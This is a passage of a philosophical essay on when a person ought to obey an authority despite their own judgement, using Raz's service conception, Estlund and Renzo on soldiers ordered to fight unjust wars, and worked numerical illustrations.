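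People often have good reason to treat a decision as Jeremy does, though he may sound thoughtless. Raz's example in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) is an arbitrator. Suppose two neighbours, Ann and Ben, can't agree on who should pay for a new fence, and ask an arbitrator to decide. She hears them both and rules that each should pay half. Ann still thinks she should pay less, because she paid for the last repair. But if Ann deducts the repair from her half, there was no point in going to the arbitrator, whose task was to take such things into account. Raz allows that the parties may ignore the decision if the arbitrator was drunk or had taken a bribe, or if important new evidence turns up. Otherwise, they can no longer use the arguments they asked her to weigh as grounds for acting differently.

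### Raz's three theses

Raz calls his theory the service conception of authority, because he thinks that authorities exist to serve the people under them. It consists of three theses:

1. **Dependence thesis.** An authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.
2. **Normal justification thesis.** The normal way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that the person will probably comply better with the reasons that apply to them by accepting the directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly.
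3. **Pre-emption thesis.** A directive is a reason for action that replaces some of the subject's other reasons, instead of being added to them.

According to the dependence thesis, the arbitrator should consider who damaged the old fence, but not which neighbour once invited her to dinner. The reasons that apply to a person need not be selfish. Jeremy's reasons may include a duty to help wounded comrades, and an order that helps him fulfil this duty serves him in Raz's sense, even if it puts him in danger.

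Parry and Viehoff, in *Instrumental Authority and Its Challenges*, list four ways in which an authority can meet the normal justification thesis. It can coordinate many people, save them from having to work out what to do, know more than they do, or keep their vices and weaknesses from distorting their decisions. Jeremy's officer might be coordinating several units, or might know that a field hospital has run out of transport. Jeremy might also be a poor judge because the tradesman is his cousin. The fallibility argument rests on the authority's better knowledge and freedom from such distortions. If the officer is supposed to be a better judge of morality as well as transport, Jeremy needs a way to find this out, and John had the same difficulty with Stephanie.

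The pre-emption thesis was Raz's most original contribution. Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, defines what Raz called an exclusionary reason as "a reason not to act for certain reasons". If an officer with authority orders Jeremy to hand over his van, Jeremy has a new reason to do so and also a reason not to act on the inconvenience. If a friend had only asked to borrow the van, he could refuse because lending it would be inconvenient.

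Perry, in *Second-Order Reasons* (1989), explains that weighing the excluded reasons again would be double-counting. The officer should already have considered the tradesman's loss, so if Jeremy weighs that loss against the order, he counts it twice. This applies only to reasons that the officer was supposed to consider. Raz accepts that an authority may have power over only some kinds of act, and that its directives may exclude only some kinds of reason. Jeremy can therefore consistently obey the order to take the van and refuse an order to commit an atrocity.

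### How much Jeremy gains by obeying

Suppose that Jeremy and his officer face a series of decisions with two options each. In this invented example, Jeremy chooses correctly 70 per cent of the time and the officer 90 per cent, and their errors are independent. In 100 decisions, they will both be right in 63 and both wrong in 3. They will disagree about the other 34, and the officer will be right in 27 of these, or about 79 per cent. If Jeremy always obeys, he will therefore do the right thing 90 times in 100 instead of 70.

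This gain doesn't depend on the errors being independent. Suppose Jeremy and the officer tend to make the same mistakes because the same army trained them. They will disagree less often, but the officer will be right in a larger share of their disagreements. Jeremy will still be right 90 per cent of the time if he always obeys.

Raz used this kind of reasoning to argue that Jeremy should do more than give the officer's view some extra weight. If Jeremy forms his own judgement first and then gives the order extra weight, he will adopt the officer's view in some disagreements and keep his own in others. Unless he has further information, he will be right in only about 21 per cent of the disagreements in which he keeps his own view, so he would do better to follow the officer in all of them.

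Perry accepts this for the sake of argument but does not think it is absolutely obvious. Jeremy is most likely to hold out when he feels most confident, and his confidence may be evidence that he is right. If so, he may do better by making some exceptions.

### When exceptions help

Suppose Jeremy and the officer have disagreed 100 times, which would take about 294 decisions at these rates. Jeremy considers overriding the officer in the ten disagreements where he is most confident.

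| What Jeremy does | Correct decisions in 100 disagreements | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows his own judgement | 21 | 70% |
| Always obeys | 79 | 90% |
| Overrides in 10 and is right in 8 | 85 | 92% |
| Overrides in 10 and is right in 4 | 77 | 89% |

If he is right in eight of the ten, he corrects eight of the officer's mistakes and adds two of his own, a net gain of six. If he is right in only four, he corrects four and adds six, a net loss of two. To reduce mistakes overall, he must be right in more than half of the cases where he overrides the officer, although he is right in only about a fifth of all their disagreements.

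This requires a very reliable sense of when the officer has blundered. Just to break even, Jeremy must feel sure the officer has blundered almost four times as often when he is right as when he is wrong. To be right in eight overrides out of ten, he needs a ratio of about 15 to one. In the last row the ratio is about two and a half to one, so his conviction is real evidence in his favour, but he still does worse by acting on it than by obeying.

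How reliable Jeremy's conviction needs to be also depends on how reliable the officer is. If the officer were right only 75 per cent of the time, Jeremy would gain by acting on a conviction that was just 1.3 times as common when Jeremy was right as when he was wrong. If the officer were right 99 per cent of the time, it would have to be more than 42 times as common. Perry likewise argues that how sure people should be before they stop deferring can vary with the person, the situation and the authority. If an authority is only moderately better than its subjects and is sometimes erratic, they may do best to stop deferring when they are fairly sure, rather than certain, that it has made a mistake.

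Parry and Viehoff draw a stronger conclusion from the possibility of better policies. They argue that an authority's directives do not become binding by improving a person's conduct if the person could adopt an alternative that would improve it more. Even if Jeremy does better by obeying than by relying on his own judgement, he should check certain orders with the quartermaster, or make the exceptions in the third row, if he would do better still that way. But the alternative has to be one he can carry out, given his weaknesses. If he can't tell which disagreements are due to the officer's mistakes and which to his own, he may still do best never to second-guess the officer.

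The table also treats all mistakes as equally bad, so needlessly taking a van counts the same as needlessly killing its owner. If obeying the four orders Jeremy was right to override would have killed innocent people, and obeying the six he was wrong to override would only have moved some furniture, he did well to make the exceptions. This suggests that he should override the officer's serious mistakes and put up with the minor ones.

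### Great mistakes and clear mistakes

Raz thought that an exception for great mistakes would defeat the purpose of having an authority. He distinguished great mistakes from clear ones. Suppose someone adds up about thirty numbers. If exactly one of them has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps by less than one. But the total could also be wrong by thousands, and no one could tell without redoing the addition.

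To find great mistakes, Jeremy would have to redo the officer's reasoning, and so rely on the judgement that obedience was supposed to replace. He can notice a clear mistake without redoing the reasoning. Perry reports that Raz declined to say whether clearly wrong directives are binding, but thought an authority could still do its job if they weren't. Perry adds that noticing a clear mistake takes at least some familiarity with the reasoning, just as people have to look at the column to notice the decimal fraction.

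An order to seize a van that burned out last week is a clear mistake but does little harm. An order to seize the only van that delivers insulin to a remote village might be a great mistake, but Jeremy may have no way of knowing what the van carries.

However, Jeremy can often see how bad a mistake would be without knowing whether there has been one. If the officer orders him to shoot the tradesman, he knows that an innocent man will die if the order is wrong. He can tell, without redoing the officer's reasoning, that he should be much surer of this order than of an order to take the van. Raz's distinction shows that people can't always pick out the great mistakes, but it doesn't show that they should obey an order to kill as readily as an order to take a van.

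### Telling a clear moral mistake from a strong feeling

The missing decimal fraction is a clear mistake because a quick check on the total is more reliable than the addition. Some orders allow a similar check. If the officer tells Jeremy to punish a man for a theft that took place while the man was in hospital, Jeremy can look at the hospital's records. If an order contradicts the officer's own standing instructions, Jeremy can point to both. He does not need strong feelings to find these mistakes, and the officer would probably admit them.

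Other orders seem clearly wrong even though they rest on no factual mistake. If Jeremy were told to torture a child for the unit's amusement, he would be more certain that this was wrong than of any theory explaining why. But a soldier who has grown up despising the enemy may feel just as certain that an order to share his rations with prisoners is outrageous. Neither man can tell from how certain he feels whether the order is clearly mistaken.

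They can ask what they are reacting to. Jeremy can point to the child's pain, which would matter to him whoever the child was. The other soldier may find that he would think the order reasonable if he were the prisoner, or that he objects only to who would get the food. He can also ask someone who has no grudge against the prisoners. These checks rely on moral judgement too, but they can expose a bias that he would not notice by asking himself how sure he felt.

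Some prejudices will survive these checks, particularly if everyone he can ask shares them. So a fallible person can recognise some clear moral mistakes, but his prejudices will sometimes lead him to see one where there is none. According to the table, he can tolerate a few such errors if he makes few exceptions and is right about most of them. He can tolerate more when wrongly disobeying would do little harm and wrongly obeying would do a great deal.

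### Whether a better judge's order creates a duty

Jeremy's order might be good evidence about what he should do without giving him a duty to do it. Perry compares following an authority with carrying an umbrella because there is a 20 per cent chance of rain. Someone who knew whether it was going to rain would ignore the forecast. The forecast is a substitute for that knowledge, and Perry thinks a wiser person's directive works the same way. It affects how someone should try to do what they ought to do, without changing what that is. A promise does change it, because someone who has promised to help a friend move house ought to help even if they would otherwise have had better things to do.

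Hurd, in *Challenging Authority*, uses a similar distinction against Raz. Raz had described someone who must decide on a business offer by the end of the evening but is too tired to trust their own judgement, to show that people can have a reason not to act on their own view of the merits. Hurd replies that tiredness is only evidence that the person may be weighing the offer badly, which gives them a reason to doubt that the deal is as good as it looks but not to set aside its real merits. Hurd concludes that the usual idea of practical authority is incoherent, and that if laws have any authority, it must be theoretical.

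Perry is less critical and thinks Raz's analysis is essentially sound, as long as it is understood as a strategy for people who are unsure what to do. Raz and Hurd could therefore often give Jeremy the same practical advice. If his officer is a much better judge, he should usually do what the officer says, whether the order replaces his own reasons or is merely strong evidence about them. But if the order is only evidence, he has no reason to ignore other evidence, including his own strong conviction that the officer is wrong. Treating the order as evidence fits the exceptions in the table better than a rule that he must never reopen the question.

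An authority that coordinates people can change what they ought to do, as Perry accepts. Once other soldiers are waiting at a bridge for the van, Jeremy has a reason to bring it that he didn't have before the officer made the plan. But understanding ethics better than its subjects doesn't by itself allow an authority to change what they ought to do. If it was wrong to take the van, the tradesman has a complaint even if Jeremy had every reason to trust the officer. Parry and Viehoff likewise argue that when an authority only makes up for its subjects' ignorance or bias, people who violate someone's rights by obeying it may still owe the victim compensation.

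### Wolff's objection from autonomy

Robert Paul Wolff objected to obedience even when it leads to better decisions. In *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), he argued that people have a duty to be autonomous, which means deciding for themselves what they ought to do and taking responsibility for it. They may learn about their duties from others, but only as mathematicians learn from other mathematicians, by hearing arguments and seeing that they are valid. An autonomous person may do what someone else commands, but not because of the command.

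Jeremy breaks this rule. He thinks his friend may be right about the van, but he won't let this affect what he does. On Wolff's view, he has stopped doing the thinking that his responsibility requires, but he is still responsible for taking the van, because people who hand over their decisions to someone else remain responsible for what they do.

One reply is that choosing to defer can be a use of one's own judgement. Moore mentions Ulysses, who knew that he would decide better before he heard the Sirens than while he was listening to them. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged to be released. Keeping his hands free would not have made him more responsible. Similarly, if Jeremy knows that he can't be impartial about his cousin's van, he may be using good judgement when he leaves the decision to his officer.

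Wolff could accept much of this. He imagines being on a sinking ship where the captain is giving orders about the lifeboats and everyone else is obeying. He may decide to do as the captain says, because disobeying would cause dangerous confusion. But he says he is then acting on his own decision and is not acknowledging that the captain has authority over him.

So part of the dispute is about what to call obedience. Wolff and Raz still disagree about cases where a person has good reason to trust an authority in general but thinks a particular order is mistaken. Wolff's passenger goes along with the captain because he can see for himself that confusion would be dangerous. Jeremy may see no reason to take the van except that the officer ordered it. If he obeys only when the merits of an order convince him, he will do the right thing 70 per cent of the time in the illustration, when he could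 have done it 90 per cent of the time. The tradesmen and wounded soldiers who suffer from the extra mistakes might reasonably ask why his autonomy should matter more than they do.

Hurd thinks that Wolff's objection rests on a claim about rationality, because Wolff uses "autonomous judgement" to mean judgement that follows the principles of practical reason. If so, the objection is much weaker when it is rational to follow someone else's judgement. But the reply from choice justifies only deference that a person keeps under review. Ulysses gave up control for an afternoon, for a reason he understood, to a crew carrying out his own instructions. If Jeremy decided once, at eighteen, to do whatever the army told him for the rest of his life, he could hardly say at forty that he was still exercising that judgement.

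### Rachels and Quinn on obedience to God

James Rachels turned the objection from autonomy into an argument that God does not exist. In *God and Human Attitudes* (1971), he argued that worshipping a being means recognising that it has an unqualified claim to one's obedience. The argument runs as follows:

1. If any being is God, it must be a fitting object of worship.
2. No being can be a fitting object of worship, because worship requires people to give up their role as autonomous moral agents.
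3. Therefore, no being is God.

Rachels argued, much as Kant had said of Jesus, that people must judge whether a being is good before they can recognise it as God. If its command seems wrong to them after their best thinking, they have a reason to deny that it is God. Believers therefore cannot justify suspending their moral judgement by saying that they are deferring to a perfectly good God who commands only what is right.

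Philip Quinn argued in *Divine Commands and Moral Requirements* (1978) that an autonomous person can hold both that everyone must obey God's genuine commands unconditionally and that no command is genuine if they would reject it on moral grounds after reflection. Such a person never has to choose between obeying God and following their own judgement, because whenever the two seem to conflict, they conclude that the command isn't God's.

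This answers Rachels, who claimed that unqualified obedience and autonomy are incompatible. However, a person who follows Quinn's suggestion gives up most of the benefit that the fallibility argument promises. If they reject every command they still disagree with after reflection, God's better judgement can never correct a moral belief they refuse to reconsider. They can still benefit when a command makes them think again, or when they have no firm opinion.

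Believers who accept a shocking command, as Quinn later allowed they might, can't use his answer to Rachels. They would have to say, as Jeremy might, that they have judged for themselves that God is the better judge. This defence is stronger for God than for an officer, because God makes no mistakes. But they must still be sure that the command is God's, and they can no longer use its content as a safeguard.

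### Better judgement and the right to command

A passing stranger who was wiser than the arbitrator could advise Ann and Ben about the fence but, like the retired judge with her neighbours, could not give them orders. If Ann and Ben ignored the arbitrator, she could complain, because they had agreed to accept her decision. They may have chosen her for her better judgement, but their agreement gave her the right to settle the dispute.

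Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, denies that the normal justification thesis explains either when an individual should accept someone as an authority or when a state is legitimate. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the thesis fails to explain what makes a democratic authority legitimate. It might fail, for example, in the case of a retired economist who could write a fairer tax law than any parliament. Her neighbours might follow the reasons that apply to them better by paying what she told them to, but she would have no right to tax them, because nobody elected her.

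Raz can answer some of these cases. In *The Problem of Authority*, which revises and defends the service conception, he also requires that, on the matter in question, acting on the right reasons be more important than deciding for oneself. A mother may know better than her son whom he should marry, but she has no authority to choose his wife, because it matters that he chooses for himself. This condition also limits the fallibility argument, since people may make some decisions for themselves even if they are likely to make them badly.

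The condition does less to explain why the economist cannot tax her neighbours. Taxpayers need not each decide for themselves how much to pay, and they accept that a legislature may decide for them. Raz could say that the economist's orders would not coordinate anyone, because nobody else would follow them. That is true in practice, but even if the rest of her street followed them, a neighbour who refused could still ask what gave her the right to demand his money.

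People also accept moral decisions from bodies they don't think wiser than themselves. A hospital's ethics committee can stop a doctor from starting a study, and the doctor must comply even if she understands its ethics better than the committee does. Dowding argues that such committees get their authority from their institutional and legal position, as building inspectors do, and not from any special insight into what is right.

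Jeremy's officer may likewise get the right to command him from the law or from the oath Jeremy took when he enlisted, in which case it would not depend on the officer's being correct 90 per cent of the time. Jeremy may then have a duty to obey an officer whose judgement is no better than his own, while a wiser civilian who told him to leave the van alone could only give him advice.

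## The soldier ordered to fight an unjust war: obeying a genuine authority that is mistaken

An officer's right to command may be enough to oblige Jeremy to take the van. An order to go to war is harder to justify in this way, because people will die if it is mistaken. Suppose a democratic government debates for months whether a neighbouring country is about to attack, honestly concludes that it is, and orders an invasion. The order reaches Maria, a sergeant, through the usual chain of command. She knows who sent it and what it means, but she has followed the debate and thinks the neighbour is no threat.

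Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) gives the traditional answer that soldiers are responsible for how they fight, including whether they spare civilians, but not for whether their country should be at war. Jeff McMahan and other philosophers, known as revisionists, reply that the neighbour's soldiers have done nothing to lose their right to life, so Maria would do wrong by killing them, whoever gave the order.

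### The jailer who knows that the court was wrong

David Estlund, in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), looks for a position between these two. He begins with a jailer, Jason, who has watched a trial on television and knows that the jury convicted an innocent man. The trial was fair and the jurors did their best, but they ignored evidence that should have cleared the man. Jason could let him escape a 20-year sentence without anyone finding out it was deliberate. Estlund thinks Jason should keep him in jail.

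For readers who disagree, Estlund changes the example so that the prisoner did embezzle $1,000. No just sentence for this would exceed five years, but the court gave him 20. After the fifth year, Jason is knowingly jailing someone who deserves no more punishment. Even so, few people think jailers should release prisoners whenever they consider a sentence too long.

Jason can say that his job is to carry out the sentence and that the court has dealt with the question of guilt. He could not say this if the citizens had simply voted on whom they wanted in jail. Such a vote might be perfectly fair, with everyone, including the defendant, getting one vote, but nobody would be trying to find out whether the defendant was guilty.

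According to the fallibility argument, Jason should obey because he is more likely to be wrong than the court. In Estlund's example, the court is wrong and Jason knows it, but he must still obey because a responsible public process is entitled to have its decision carried out even when it is mistaken. If Estlund is right, a person can have a duty to act against their own moral judgement even when they are confident and correct.

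Estlund extends this to Elizabeth, an executioner who knows the condemned man is innocent. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the death penalty is just for the guilty. Anyone who thinks Jason should obey and Elizabeth should not has to explain why death makes the difference, since 20 years in prison is also a terrible harm. McMahan held that some acts are too objectionable for any institution to make permissible, and that executing a person one knows to be innocent is certainly one of them. Drawing such a line need not be arbitrary. We don't need a separate principle to explain why a farmer may be justified in flooding a neighbour's field to save the village's winter grain, but not in drowning the neighbour.

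### What Estlund requires of the state

Maria's order binds her, on Estlund's view, only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It comes from a legitimate authority, and she would have to obey it if the war were just.
2. It results from an honest, competent and lawful effort to go to war only when war is just. The effort must include vigorous public debate, and people must be able to see that it tends to get the answer right. Estlund calls this the honest mistake standard.
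3. It is reasonably close to what would be just if the facts were as the government says.
4. The government's view of the facts is reasonably close to what the evidence supports.

The last two conditions give the authority what Estlund calls a range of error. An order to give prisoners two meals a day instead of three, to save food, might be binding even if it is unjust, but an order to torture them would not be binding. Estlund also allows that there may be a duty to protest before obeying.

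He thinks the process must be democratic in certain ways because, although some people probably are better judges of war than others, reasonable people disagree about who they are. John faced a similar problem when he tried to find out whether Stephanie was a moral expert. A state that left the decision to the wise could not justify its choice of wise people to everyone else, whereas public debate and elections do not require anyone to decide who is wise.

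Estlund says declarations of war have often lacked the authority to bind soldiers, because governments restrict debate or deceive the public. The people who decide may also know too little about the enemy's history and likely reactions, or supporters of war may have far more power than opponents. All politics has such faults to some degree, so Estlund does not think every one of them removes a government's authority. But he finds no decent reason to believe that anyone in Nazi Germany was looking after justice. Walzer excused Hitler's general Erwin Rommel as a loyal servant of the state who followed the rules of war. Estlund thinks Rommel should have refused to fight if he had an acceptable alternative.

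The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a less clear case. Estlund supposes that the war was just only if Iraq was a serious threat, and that the American political system met the honest mistake standard. On those assumptions, a soldier who believed with good reason that Iraq was no threat would still have had to fight, as long as the official view was not too unreasonable. If he believed the official claims were irrational or dishonest, he might have been permitted or even required to refuse.

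So although Maria may not refuse to fight merely because she thinks the war is unjust, she must still judge the process that led to it. Parts of that process are easier to judge than the war itself. She can see whether newspapers printed the case against the war and whether its opponents could speak in parliament. But a government that lies about its intelligence reports will try to hide the lie, and she may not find out until the war is over.

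### Renzo's presumption in favour of obeying

In *Political Authority and Unjust Wars*, Massimo Renzo (2018) argues that when a legitimate state, democratic or not, orders its members in good faith to fight, they have a pro tanto duty to obey, meaning a real duty that other duties can outweigh. To be legitimate, a state must be reasonably just, which includes protecting its members' basic human rights and not intentionally violating those of foreigners. He bases the duty on the claim that without states, nobody could enforce people's rights or settle what they are, and that states can do this only if their orders bind even when mistaken.

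Renzo compares the soldier's position to that of a nurse under a doctor's authority. A doctor sincerely trying to save a patient orders the nurse to give a pill that will in fact kill the patient. Renzo thinks the nurse has a pro tanto duty to give it, because nobody would want to be in a hospital where nurses treated every instruction as mere advice. But a nurse with very strong evidence that the pill is lethal should refuse.

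Raz held that an order replaces some of the subject's own reasons. Renzo thinks it creates only a presumption that the subject should disregard them. Maria, a soldier ordered to fight, may weigh the lives of the people she would kill if she is justified in believing that the state has made a mistake and is sufficiently confident of it. Her duty not to kill innocent people will then normally outweigh her duty to obey. If she does not meet both conditions, she must fight, and Renzo regards her as justified, not merely excused, even if the war is unjust.

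She must also investigate whether the command is mistaken, and the likelier and more serious a mistake would be, the more thorough she must be. An order to fight a war requires a great deal of scrutiny, while a traffic light that may be unnecessary requires none.

Suppose Maria has studied the evidence and is justifiably confident that the neighbour is harmless, but the government's contrary view is not unreasonable. Estlund would have her fight, whereas Renzo would have her refuse. Renzo's theory is closer to the fallibility argument because it makes her duty to obey depend on her uncertainty. He deliberately leaves open how confident she must be to refuse, although in a disputed war whether she must fight depends almost entirely on this.

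### The people across the border

Renzo had already criticised Estlund's account in *Democratic authority and the duty to fight unjust wars* (2013). In *Fighting Unjust Wars* (2025), his reply to three critics in a *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* symposium on his own theory, he explains what is wrong with comparing the soldier to the jailer. The prisoner lives under the same court as Jason, the jailer. If the prisoner has a duty to accept the decisions of his country's legitimate institutions, even mistaken ones, then the verdict that binds Jason to hold him also binds him to stay. But if Denmark mistakenly invades Sweden, the Swedes have no duty to accept the Danish decision.

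Many people would not blame an innocent prisoner for escaping, so his duty to stay may be weak. But he had a lawyer, a hearing and a chance to appeal, whereas the Swedes had no part in the Danish debate and nobody in it was responsible for representing them.

McMahan called the idea that a state's order could justify its soldiers in killing such people "a form of moral alchemy". He asked how people's political relations with one another could give them a right to kill others that they would otherwise lack. Renzo answers that the order takes no rights away from the Swedes. It gives the Danes a reason to fight, which other reasons may outweigh. The Swedes may defend themselves, and the Danes may owe them compensation and an apology. He adds that the Swedes also benefit when legitimate states decide in good faith whether to go to war, because otherwise less scrupulous groups would do the fighting.

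In *War, Legitimacy, and Democracy*, the first of the three commentaries, Thomas Christiano (2025) doubts this comparison because ordinary police might be able to suppress armed groups within a country even if the state had no power to wage war. He also asks why Renzo does not consider a world where states can oblige their soldiers to fight in just wars but not in unjust ones. The Swedes would presumably prefer that world if it were achievable.

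Even if Renzo is right about the benefit, that benefit can explain only why Danish soldiers should usually trust their government. Swedes who usually gain from that trust have not thereby agreed to be killed when it is misplaced.

### Whether a mistaken order binds at all

Christiano suggests that a state has no authority to wage an unjust war, so its soldiers have no duty to fight in one. Luciano Venezia had argued for a similar view in *Mistaken Authority and Obligation* (2020). On Venezia's view, an order that an authority is permitted to issue falls within its jurisdiction and creates an obligation, but an order it is not permitted to issue creates none, even if given in good faith.

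Renzo replies, much as Raz did about great mistakes, that people would then have to redo the authority's work. Factories, for example, would have to check the science behind every rule on industrial waste.

Renzo compares the soldier's order to a promise. Suppose you promise to turn on a friend's garden sprinklers while she is away, then discover as you reach for the switch that this will electrocute her neighbour. You must not turn them on, but Renzo thinks your promise did bind you and a more important duty now overrides it. If unforeseen harm stopped promises from binding, he says, nobody could rely on one without first making sure that keeping it would harm no one. If you had known about the danger beforehand, however, you could not have bound yourself at all.

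However, people can reasonably rely on something without checking that it is valid. A shopkeeper accepts banknotes without testing them, although a forged note is worth nothing. Similarly, an order to fight an unjust war might be invalid even though some soldiers are justified in believing it is valid. Like the trainee who kept silent for a supervisor with a hidden motive, those soldiers would be acting wrongly, but for good reasons.

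Victor Tadros's *To Do, To Die, To Reason Why* (2020) questions whether Renzo's theory can explain why good faith matters. If states have authority because they help people to act justly, an honest order to fight an unjust war seems to help no more than a cynical one. Tadros also denies that people need binding orders to coordinate, since they could agree to follow a machine that chose at random. Renzo answers that people who have agreed to this have already solved their coordination problem. This is a fair reply, but the need for a common plan in a just war does little to support an order to invade unjustly, since an unjust invasion becomes more deadly when everyone follows the plan.

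Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, objects to Renzo's theory on grounds of severity. Suppose that obeying would help bring about the collapse of civilisation and that refusing would have only slight downsides. On Renzo's theory, a soldier who correctly believes this, but is not quite confident enough, must obey. Estlund thinks nobody should accept that. But if such a case is an exception to the duty to obey, a revisionist can ask why the killing of innocent people should not be an exception too.

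Renzo answers that a war may also be necessary to prevent the collapse of civilisation. If orders stopped being binding whenever soldiers had some reason to fear a terrible injustice, a state could not count on its army in the wars that mattered most. This shows that fighting an unjust war and refusing to fight a necessary one can both be disastrous, but not that the two mistakes are equally likely or equally bad in every war.

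Christiano also asks why a state must be legitimate in general before it can oblige anyone to fight, since a mostly unjust state might be right to resist an attack and give good orders for doing so. Renzo points out that such a state would use the same taxes to pay for its army and for persecuting a minority. He compares the state to a crime family that feeds the poor and keeps other criminals away. People may have good reason to do what the family asks, but it has no right to their obedience. Similarly, soldiers of an unjust state could have a duty to protect their neighbours from an invader, whether or not the state ordered them to.

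### The outvoted soldier

Christiano next imagines a democracy in which the majority thinks a probable future attack justifies striking first, while the minority thinks only a nearly certain attack would. After a long debate, each side is confident in its view and has good reasons for it, and the majority votes for war. On Renzo's theory, the minority may refuse to fight. Christiano objects that people treat their fellow citizens as equals by accepting a fair vote, even one they lose. But the foreigners they would kill had no vote. He concludes that an outvoted soldier faces a moral dilemma between her duty to her fellow citizens and her duty to the victims.

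Renzo proposes testing such dilemmas by asking whether each side would have a legitimate complaint if the decision went against it. A young Frenchman in the Second World War must choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French forces. Whichever he chooses, someone can reasonably complain. But if he joined the Free French and broke only a promise to water his neighbour's plants, the neighbour would have no reasonable complaint. Renzo thinks that a soldier's fellow citizens have no legitimate complaint if she refuses to kill people she is justifiably confident are innocent.

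If the soldier refuses to fight, her fellow citizens may have some complaint, since they honestly believe that they are in danger and were counting on her. But their complaint is much weaker than that of the people she would otherwise kill. Losing a vote can oblige citizens to help pay for a bridge they consider useless, because they share in the costs and benefits of living under common rules. It is much harder to see how losing a vote could oblige them to kill someone who does not live under those rules.

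### Jose and Hana

In *Soldiers and Moral Tragedy*, Christopher Kutz (2025) describes Jose, a volunteer from a reasonably just state. Jose knows that people dispute whether the war is justified, but he accepts his government's word and fights within the rules. Years later, he learns that the case for the war rested on lies. Kutz then imagines him meeting Hana, whose husband he killed.

Kutz doubts that soldiers like Jose would ever reach Renzo's threshold. A government has an answer to every criticism of its war, so a soldier can nearly always tell himself that the matter is unclear. In practice, Renzo's theory would then have much the same results as Walzer's. Renzo had said that some wars are so obviously unjust that very few soldiers would fail to notice. But in disputed wars, a high threshold would give people like Hana's husband almost no protection.

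Kutz also thinks Jose cannot answer Hana by saying that he was justified and that her objections should go to his president. In his view, Jose ought to feel regret, and Hana has something to forgive. Kutz takes this as a sign that Jose was in a tragic position, with a duty to obey and a duty to resist, neither of which outweighed the other.

Renzo agrees about the regret but not about the tragedy. He cites Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel terrible and may want to apologise, although he had no duty to act differently. Jose can feel the same way. But Kutz adds that Jose could have discovered the injustice at the time. If Jose took his government's word because that was easier than investigating, he is more like a driver who never checked his brakes, because he failed in a duty that Renzo himself imposes.

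Estlund finds it paradoxical that Renzo's soldier, Jose, can act permissibly and still wrong the people he kills. He suggests that once the duty to obey prevails, only the state wrongs them. Renzo replies that if so, Jose would have nothing to apologise for, and his victims' innocence would have given him no reason not to kill them. Venezia and Rodrigo Sánchez Brígido press the opposite objection in *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* (2023). As Renzo reports it, they deny that Jose was justified, because people who kill the innocent without justification act against the reasons they have. Renzo answers that this assumes what they need to prove, since he thinks the duty to obey can justify the killing.

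### Killing in defence of a country's independence

Estlund also tries to show that obedience could matter more than people expect. In his example, a country called Crushia sends a million soldiers, most of them forced to fight, to conquer its neighbour, Nukraine. They kill or severely injure about 450,000 people during the war, fewer than one for every two invaders. Most of the invaders are no immediate danger to anyone most of the time. If only a threat of death or injury could justify killing, Nukraine would more or less have to surrender. Many people would reject that conclusion, so they seem to accept killing people who are neither guilty nor dangerous to save a country's independence.

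Estlund thinks it less clear that a private citizen of Nukraine could permissibly kill the same invaders on her own initiative. If she could not, then a soldier's orders make a moral difference. He claims only that neither side can treat its own view as obvious.

Renzo replies that an order may be necessary for a killing to be justified without being a reason to kill. In many countries people must be 18 to drink alcohol legally, but being 18 is no reason to have a drink. The citizens' interest in governing themselves, rather than the order, could justify the killing, and nobody's life goes worse merely because someone disobeys.

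This is convincing, but it makes Renzo's own position harder to defend. He accepts that the value of obedience can never outweigh innocent lives. So a soldier below the threshold must obey only because she is not yet permitted to weigh those lives in her decision.

### When the soldier is unsure

McMahan held that a soldier unsure whether a war is just should presume that not fighting is morally safer. Killing innocent people is normally worse than failing to save them, so wrongly fighting is normally worse than wrongly refusing. Renzo makes the opposite presumption when a legitimate state gives the order in good faith. Estlund says that appeals to caution replace the question of what soldiers ought to do with the question of what they ought to do when they do not know. But Maria may have to act before she can answer the first question.

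Suppose, as an illustration, that she weighs her credence that the war is unjust against the cost of each mistake.

| Credence that the war is unjust | If wrongly fighting is three times as bad as wrongly refusing | If wrongly refusing is three times as bad as wrongly fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Fight | Fight |
| 40% | Refuse | Fight |
| 60% | Refuse | Fight |
| 90% | Refuse | Refuse |

In the middle column she should refuse once her credence is above 25 per cent, and in the last column only once it is above 75 per cent. The middle column resembles McMahan's presumption and the last resembles Renzo's, so much of their disagreement about doubtful wars could come from different estimates of how bad each mistake would be.

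The harm done by disobeying also varies from one order to another. If Maria refuses to guard her own border against an advancing army, people behind her may die, whereas if she refuses to join an invasion of a distant country, the war will probably go on much as before and she will have killed nobody. Renzo himself notes that even widespread disobedience does not usually endanger a state. But Kutz points out that small countries rely on their allies' soldiers to come when ordered. If those soldiers all stopped to consider the merits of the war, larger neighbours would have less to fear.

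The government's decision is also evidence about whether the war is just. Suppose that before the announcement Maria was 60 per cent sure that an invasion would be unjust, and that her government would approve 80 per cent of just wars and 40 per cent of unjust ones. The announcement should lower her confidence that the war is unjust to about 43 per cent, but she should still refuse if wrongly fighting is three times as bad as wrongly refusing. If her government would approve unjust wars as readily as just ones, its decision should not change her confidence. In almost every war at least one side is in the wrong, and that side's government usually claims that its cause is just.

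### Orders that are obviously unlawful

The law gives soldiers more definite instructions, though mainly about how to fight. Under international law, only leaders can commit the crime of aggression, so an ordinary soldier does not commit it by serving in an unjust war. Soldiers also have little chance of getting a court to rule on a war in advance. Kutz mentions an American army captain who sued in 2016 over his orders to fight the Islamic State. A federal court dismissed the case, partly because it thought political institutions should decide such questions.

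War crimes are different. The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried leading Nazis in 1945 and 1946, ruled out superior orders as a defence and let judges consider them only as a reason for a lighter punishment. Estlund agrees with the result, because the defendants could not have thought their orders came from an honest attempt to be just. But he does not think "I was following orders" is always a bad answer.

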